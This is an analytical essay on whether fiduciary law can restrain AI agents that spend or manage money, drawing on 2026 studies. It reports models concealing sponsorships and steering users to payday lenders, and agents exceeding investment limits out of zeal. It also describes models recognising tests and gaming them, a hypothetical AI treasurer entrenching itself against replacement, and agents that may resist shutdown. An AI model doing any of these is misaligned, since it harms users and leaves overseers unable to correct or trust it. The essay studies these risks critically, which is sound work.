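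In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. The models often mentioned a sponsored alternative anyway. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average and hid the price in 21%, although Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the least likely to recommend the sponsored flight in the first experiment, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship in the second. Tests therefore need to measure separately whether an agent chooses well for the user and whether it discloses conflicts of interest.

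In the third, more serious experiment, a user in financial trouble asked for advice from a model whose instructions encouraged it to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of cases, but every other model tested did so in at least 60%.

In all three experiments, the company's instructions created the conflict. If the company were a fiduciary, an undisclosed commission would breach its duty even if the model always recommended the cheaper flight. The percentages are useful for measuring how much the conflict harms users.

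Telling a model to be loyal does not reliably make it loyal. When Wu and colleagues told models to consider only the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A deployer that relies on such an instruction needs to test it on the model it uses.

#### A simple defence for users

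Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0%, respectively.

The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700, a difference of about $750 between the midpoints. For a traveller who always follows the recommendation, asking the first group of models for a table would cut the average cost of the conflict from about $350 to less than $8 per booking.

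A comparison table helps someone who reads it before buying. When an AI agent buys without supervision, the deployer could require it to make and log the same comparison. The comparison would do little for someone who should not buy any of the products. The models with downloadable weights promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

Maier and colleagues also found that small scoring choices can greatly change the results. Their first attempt suggested that models hid sponsorships in only 3% of cases, compared with about 96% in the original work. The grading model had read the tested models' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. A published pass rate is therefore hard to trust unless others can inspect the scoring code.

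#### Whether people notice

These experiments used simulated customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 real people to choose an e-book to keep. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

| How the shop promoted the books | People who chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in spotting promoted books |
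|---|---|---|
| High in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Warnings and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This matters for any law that relies on disclosure. Equity requires a principal to know the material facts and agree, and a label that many people fail to take in does not meet that requirement.

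The experiment measured influence, not financial loss. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot persuaded kept their books about as often as the others. Once they learned which books were sponsored, about five percentage points fewer of them kept their choice. An AI agent that steers someone's pension into a fund with higher charges could do much more damage, and the saver might be just as satisfied at first.

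### Carelessness and excess of zeal

An AI agent that manages money can fail its principal even when nobody has paid it to act against the principal's interests. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models giving investment advice relied mainly on how much risk clients said they would accept, and largely ignored the rest of their circumstances. Suppose two clients say they are comfortable with risk, but one is saving for retirement in thirty years and the other needs a house deposit next year. A prudent adviser would give them very different portfolios, while a model that relied on their stated preference would give them similar ones. Letting the models search the web reduced the problem but did not remove it.

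An agent can also pursue its principal's goal too hard. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) placed eight models in economic roles such as portfolio manager, lender and employer. Across 828 cases, between 8.5% and 40.6% of the models' actions broke a rule, for example by hiding a fee or paying less than the minimum wage.

One test involved limits on how much a portfolio manager may put into one investment. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when a user openly asked them to. When they were given only a target return to reach, with no request to break a rule, one model exceeded the limit in 92% of cases, another in 94%, and two more in over 30%. Testing only whether the models refused improper requests would have missed these violations.

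The pattern did not hold for every rule. Across the whole benchmark, most models broke rules more often when a user asked them to than when they only had a target. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, broke them in 33% of cases when asked and 23% when it only had a target. A test therefore needs to include both situations.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods, letting them remember earlier periods and raising the performance target over time. Some agents obeyed the rules at first but later began to break them. A single test before deployment would not detect this, just as a trustee who checks an investment only when buying it would miss a later decline.

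Exceeding an investment limit to earn more for the client is a breach of authority but not of loyalty. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic similarly concluded that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests because they pursued their assigned tasks recklessly.

The distinction affects which remedy works. A broker that rejects any order above the limit would have stopped the portfolio managers, but it would not have stopped an agent that chose a sponsor's expensive fund within the limit. Taking away the deployer's commission would not have stopped the portfolio managers, because the deployer earned none.

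A tester can often tell the two problems apart by rerunning a decision with one thing changed, as an auditor might to detect the influence of a rebate. If the agent stops exceeding the limit when the tester removes the return target, the cause was probably zeal. A case can involve both problems, since a deployer that earns a share of the profits benefits when the agent takes too much risk with the client's money.

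### Agents that recognise a test

All these results depend on the agent behaving in the test as it would in ordinary use. A model may notice that the companies are invented or that the scenario is suspiciously neat, and behave more carefully as a result. Suppose it recognises a test with probability *r* and then never commits a breach, but otherwise commits one at a rate of *b*. The test will measure

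(1 − *r*) × *b*

If *b* is 20% and *r* is 90%, the measured rate is 2%. Running ten times as many scenarios would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 20%.

A failed test is therefore usually more informative than a passed one. The sponsor experiments are good evidence that many models will put a deployer's commission before the user's interests, because a model trying to look loyal would not have done so. But recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, since it may take more risks if it concludes that no real money is at stake.

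Comparisons within a test are more reliable than the rates themselves. Liu gave every model the same instructions under all seven tactics, so at the start no version looked more like a test than another. Instructions hidden in the other side's messages reduced faithful success by 12 percentage points compared with a cooperative opponent. This is reasonable evidence that such instructions do harm, even if the exact figure would be different in real negotiations. The evidence is weaker if the hidden instruction itself makes the negotiation look like a test to the model.

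Checking real transactions afterwards avoids much of the problem, because the agent cannot know at the time which ones an auditor will examine. If an agent steers one purchase in a hundred towards a sponsor, a random sample of 300 purchases has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The auditor would still need a record of the other offers available at the time, and of what the seller paid the deployer, to recognise the steered purchase. Such checks also find a breach only after it has happened, so they suit frequent small purchases better than a single decision about someone's life savings. For that decision, the principal would need to set a limit or require approval beforehand.

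## Whether the duties would restrain an AI agent that controls large resources

Most tests of AI agents involve a single purchase or negotiation, but a company could put an AI agent in charge of all its cash. Trust law offers some hope that this could be safe. Section 815 of the Uniform Trust Code gives trustees almost every power over trust property that an owner would have, yet they may not take any of the benefit beyond an agreed fee. Kelly explains that most settlors now give trustees very broad powers because shares and bonds need active management. Trustees of pensions, charities and family trusts invest tens of trillions of dollars on these terms. If people can manage this much wealth without owning it, perhaps AI agents can do so without any money or power of their own.

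This argument assumes that limiting how someone uses power is enough, however much power they have. It also assumes that legal sanctions work on software, and that a court can identify an AI agent's interests well enough to see when they conflict with the principal's.

### What AI agents control in late 2026

The best figures on spending by AI agents cover very small payments. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a system that lets a website quote a price to an AI agent, whose digital wallet then pays without human approval. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis has counted more than 138 million payments by AI agents on Coinbase's Base blockchain. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), the total across all blockchains is over 165 million payments, worth more than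 $50 million. That is an average of about 30 cents, and 87% of the payments were for 10 cents or less. The agents mostly bought answers from language models, followed by data and searches.

Corporate treasury, the management of a company's cash, involves much larger sums. In September 2026 the payments company Ripple added AI agents to its treasury software to help with cash management, risk analysis and reconciling accounts, according to Daodu's *Ripple Just Put AI Agents Inside Its Treasury Software* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Help Treasurers Move Faster* (2026) reports that AI agents are starting to make some urgent treasury decisions on their own. Estrada's *Bank of America wants AI to do treasury's grunt work* (2026) instead describes AI taking over the manual work while people concentrate on analysis, oversight and judgement. There seems to be no reliable figure for how much company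 money AI agents can move without approval, so it is too early to say that they already control large fortunes.

Businesses also have little reason to let AI agents own money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls it a mistake to assume that agents need their own funds to spend for a company. The company can let them draw on its accounts, which gives them control without ownership, the arrangement recommended in the hopeful argument.

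### An AI treasurer that takes nothing for itself

Suppose a furniture maker lets an AI agent manage its cash for a flat fee of $200,000 a year. The board tells this AI treasurer to make sure the company can always pay its bills, and lets it decide how much cash to hold. Over two years, it does three things:

- It raises the cash reserve from $20 million to $60 million by turning down other departments' requests for money.
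- It gets access to payroll records, contracts and sales forecasts so that it can predict payments better.
- It replaces the finance team's spreadsheets with its own system, and the two people who understood the spreadsheets leave. Replacing the AI treasurer would now take six months and cost $3 million.

All the money is still in the company's accounts, and nobody has received a commission. But the AI treasurer controls three times as much cash as before, has more information about the company than any director, and is hard to replace. These advantages make it easier to keep paying the bills and would help with most other goals too, so the AI could seek them without wanting them for their own sake. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that most goals give an agent a reason to gain power.

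The fiduciary rules deal with the three changes unevenly:

| Rule | Larger reserve | More information | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-conflict rule | Caught if the deployer's fee rises with the balance | Caught if the deployer can use the data | Doubtful |
| No-profit rule | Not caught | Caught if the deployer profits from the data | Not caught |
| Proper purpose | Caught if the aim was to gain control | Caught if the aim was to gain control | Caught if the aim was to gain control |
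| Duty of care | Caught if a prudent treasurer would hold less | Caught if the access creates needless risks | Caught if there is no backup |

How the no-conflict rule applies depends on how the deployer earns its money. If it charged 0.5% of the cash balance instead of a flat fee, the larger reserve would raise its annual fee from $100,000 to $300,000, which would be a clear conflict. Under the flat fee, the deployer gains only because the customer will find it hard to leave. Most fiduciaries want to keep their jobs, and courts do not normally treat that wish alone as a forbidden conflict.

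The no-profit rule is even less help, because the advantage an agent gains from being hard to replace can't be handed over the way a deployer can hand over a commission.

The rule on proper purpose fits the problem best in theory. The board gave the AI treasurer power over the reserve so that the company could pay its bills, and using that power to avoid being replaced would be improper. But a large reserve serves both purposes, so an auditor cannot tell from the reserve alone why the AI treasurer built it. The auditor could rerun the decision after telling the AI treasurer that a different system will take over next month. The company's bills would be the same, so if the AI treasurer chose a reserve of $25 million instead, its own position probably influenced the original figure.

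In practice, the duty of care would probably restrain an AI agent the most, but it limits the agent's power only when that power is expensive or risky for the principal. Suppose an AI treasurer holds $60 million in cash for a company that needs only $25 million. The other $35 million earns 4% interest while the company pays 7% on a bank loan of the same size, so holding the excess costs the company $1.05 million a year. A prudent treasurer would repay the loan, and would also keep a backup system. If the loan's interest rate were only 4%, holding the excess would cost nothing and might not breach the duty, although the AI treasurer would still control $60 million.

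An agent also owes fiduciary duties to each principal separately. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has warned that treasury agents with similar training and objectives could behave like a herd, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026). If 10,000 companies' agents each withdrew $5 million from the same bank on the same day, the bank would lose $50 billion in deposits, even though each agent might have been loyal and prudent towards its own company.

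### Penalising power itself

Researchers in AI safety have proposed limiting an AI agent's power directly. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives the simplest formula for discouraging an AI system from changing the world too much:

*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* measures how well the system achieves its goal, *R* measures its impact, and *μ* sets how much the impact counts against it. The system tries to maximise *U*. To turn this into a penalty on power, let *u* be the benefit to the furniture maker in dollars, and *R* the increase in the cash that the AI treasurer can move. Suppose *μ* is 1% and the extra $35 million would save the company $200,000 by preventing occasional shortages. The score is then

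$200,000 − 0.01 × $35,000,000 = −$150,000

so the AI treasurer would not build up the extra reserve. The 2017 paper also puts an upper limit on *u*, so that no benefit can justify an enormous impact. If *u* could never exceed $5 million, the AI treasurer would never accept an increase of more than $500 million.

The penalty can also block useful work. Suppose the company borrows $100 million to build a factory and wants the AI treasurer to invest the money for a month, which would earn $400,000. The penalty would be $1 million, so the AI treasurer would refuse. A trustee could accept a similar task without breaching its duties.

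The penalty also overlooks ordinary disloyalty. If two banks offer identical terms and one secretly pays the deployer $50,000 for the company's business, choosing that bank gives the AI treasurer no extra cash to move. The two approaches therefore permit different things:

| Conduct | Fiduciary duties | Penalty on power |
|---|---|---|
| Building a needless reserve that costs the company nothing | Usually permitted | Discouraged |
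| Holding $100 million for a factory | Permitted | Discouraged |
| Choosing a bank that secretly pays the deployer | Forbidden | Permitted |

Counting cash is a crude way to measure power because it leaves out information and dependence. The 2022 thesis introduced a broader method called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve various other goals. In simple simulations, the method made agents act cautiously and keep options open, but the thesis does not present it as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

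A known loophole lets an agent keep its measured power low by creating a second program that holds the power and restricts the agent. Agency law at least has a rule against this. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that a legal agent can usually appoint a subagent only if the principal seems to consent, or in an emergency when the legal agent cannot reach the principal.

#### Only the power a task needs

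A better penalty would apply only to power beyond what a task requires. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that other models could predict how much power an agent will need before it starts. The AI treasurer could then hold the $100 million for a month without a penalty, but would be penalized for keeping control of it afterwards.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) used a similar standard to test whether seven leading models take more power than they need. Each model administered a Linux computer, and a judging model flagged any steps the task didn't require. For example, a model asked to create an account with read-only access might also give itself full control of the machine. To add pressure, some tests included a threat to terminate the model if it failed too many tasks.

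Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. The researchers more often saw models game the tests or resist changes to their goals. The judge detected power-seeking every time the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, so the rates are probably not low because it missed obvious cases.

These results are fairly reassuring about short tasks. But each run lasted only ten tasks, whereas the AI treasurer built up its position over two years through steps that each looked useful. And even at a rate of 1%, an agent that performed 1,000 tasks a month would take more than it needed about ten times a month.

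#### Protecting the principal's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from people's power instead of the AI agent's. It builds on empowerment, a measure of how much someone's choices can affect what happens. If a person can choose among *n* actions and each reliably leads to a different outcome, their empowerment is log₂ *n*. Suppose the furniture maker's board once had eight workable ways to manage its cash, and can now only keep the AI treasurer or accept six months of disruption. Its empowerment has fallen from 3 to 1.

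The 2026 paper proposes that an AI agent should aim to preserve a fair total of such power across many people and over time. Dependence would then count as a harm even if the AI treasurer had gained nothing. But the calculation relies on a model of how people behave, and a mistake in that model could make the agent protect options that nobody values.

A fixed ceiling is less precise but much easier to check. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators set maximum levels of agency for AI systems, much as they set emission standards. A board could more simply cap the reserve at $25 million and have the bank block anything above that unless the board approves it. Fiduciary duties would still govern how the AI treasurer used the $25 million. This combination seems more practical than relying on either the duties or a general penalty on power alone.

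### Which sanctions still work

Fiduciary law's usual penalties come after a breach and rely on human motives, such as the wish to keep money, a licence or a good reputation. Kolt argues that these penalties may therefore not work well on AI agents.

Developers could train an AI agent to value money so that fines would deter it, but it would then have a reason to put its own finances ahead of its principal's. Kolt credits the philosopher Matthew Oliver with this point. Training an agent to value its freedom could similarly make it resist being shut down. Kolt adds that many failures are due to incompetence, which fear of a penalty would not fix.

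Orders to pay compensation or hand over a profit still deter the deployer, whatever the AI agent's motives. Unlike a human trustee, the deployer may run the same model for thousands of customers, so correcting the model once could protect all of them, but a single mistake could also harm them all. If 10,000 companies each lost $1.05 million a year by holding too much cash, the total would be $10.5 billion a year, which could be more than the deployer can pay.

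The principal can also still remove the agent, but this is harder if the principal has come to depend on it. The furniture maker would spend $3 million to replace the AI treasurer and save $1.05 million a year, so it would need nearly three years to recover the cost. Directors who expect to leave sooner might tolerate the yearly loss instead. Kolt warns that shutting down an AI agent in a high-stakes role could be very costly, and that some agents may be able to resist being shut down.

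A court can set aside a conflicted transaction without determining why the software made it, and the board can move the surplus cash back within a day. An automatic blockchain payment is harder to reverse because the seller may be anonymous or beyond a court's reach, and a court order cannot bring back the two employees who understood the spreadsheets.

#### Monitoring at machine speed

Sanctions also require someone to notice the breach. AI agents make about five payments a second, or 432,000 a day, according to FintecDaily. A person who checked one payment a minute for eight hours would check 480, so checking them all would take 900 people. That would make little sense for payments that average 30 cents, but a treasury agent could make large transfers just as quickly.

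Monitoring an AI agent is difficult for reasons besides its speed. Kolt cites other legal scholars' point that people are poor monitors of systems designed to outperform them. A second AI agent could keep up with the first, but might give its users false confidence. Even if a monitor identified every problem, someone would still have to stop them.

The best reply is that people can log, test and restrict software in ways they could not with a human trustee. Kolt accepts much of this but points out that outsiders usually know little about how a company trained and tested the model.

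Restrictions can also stop an action before it happens. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the principal. This would prevent clear crimes such as fraud, but it would do little to restrain the AI treasurer, because building a reserve, reading contracts and replacing spreadsheets are all legal.

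Limits on specific permissions, set in advance, would help more, although they partly reverse modern trust law's approach of giving trustees broad powers and using duties to control them. These limits are less of a burden when software can check a transfer against them almost instantly, but a person still has to decide whether to allow exceptions. They are therefore a good answer to Kolt for amounts, recipients and access to data, but a weaker one for decisions that require judgement, such as how much cash a company needs.

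### What counts as an AI agent's interest

The no-conflict rule applies regardless of a fiduciary's motives, which seems convenient when the fiduciary is software whose motives are hard to discover. But a court still has to identify an interest before it can find a conflict. A human trustee's interest is usually money, which an AI agent cannot own. Some earlier scholars saw this as a reason to trust software, including one quoted by Kolt who wrote that computers "do not embezzle".

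Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But these agents can fail their users because the companies that build them want to make a profit. One solution, which works well for commissions, is to treat the interests of the developer and deployer as the agent's own.

It can also cover some effects of training, such as the conflict that Lange sees in training an assistant to keep its users. If the AI treasurer's developer had rewarded models whose customers renewed their contracts, the furniture maker's dependence might result from that conflict. An auditor could look for it in the developer's training targets. But that check would not help if the AI treasurer had made itself hard to replace simply because that was a good way to keep paying the bills.

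A rule could cover that case if it defined the AI agent's interest by its position instead of its desires. The agent would need the principal's approval for any decision that directly affected its own permissions, computing power, access to data, monitoring or replacement. The reason for the decision would not matter, just as it does not matter why a trustee bought trust property. The AI treasurer would have had to ask before it got access to the payroll records or replaced the spreadsheets.

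Kolt mentions a milder alternative, under which the law would presume an AI agent was disloyal unless it could explain how its action served the user. Requiring approval seems safer, because a model's explanations of its own choices can be unreliable.

The list of decisions that need approval would have to be short, because almost everything an AI agent does affects its position slightly. Even doing its job well makes the company more likely to keep it. English judges exclude far-fetched conflicts between human fiduciaries and their principals for a similar reason. Even a well-drafted list would probably miss the AI treasurer's larger reserve, because the extra cash gave it more money to control without changing its permissions. The board would still have to decide for itself how large a reserve was too large.
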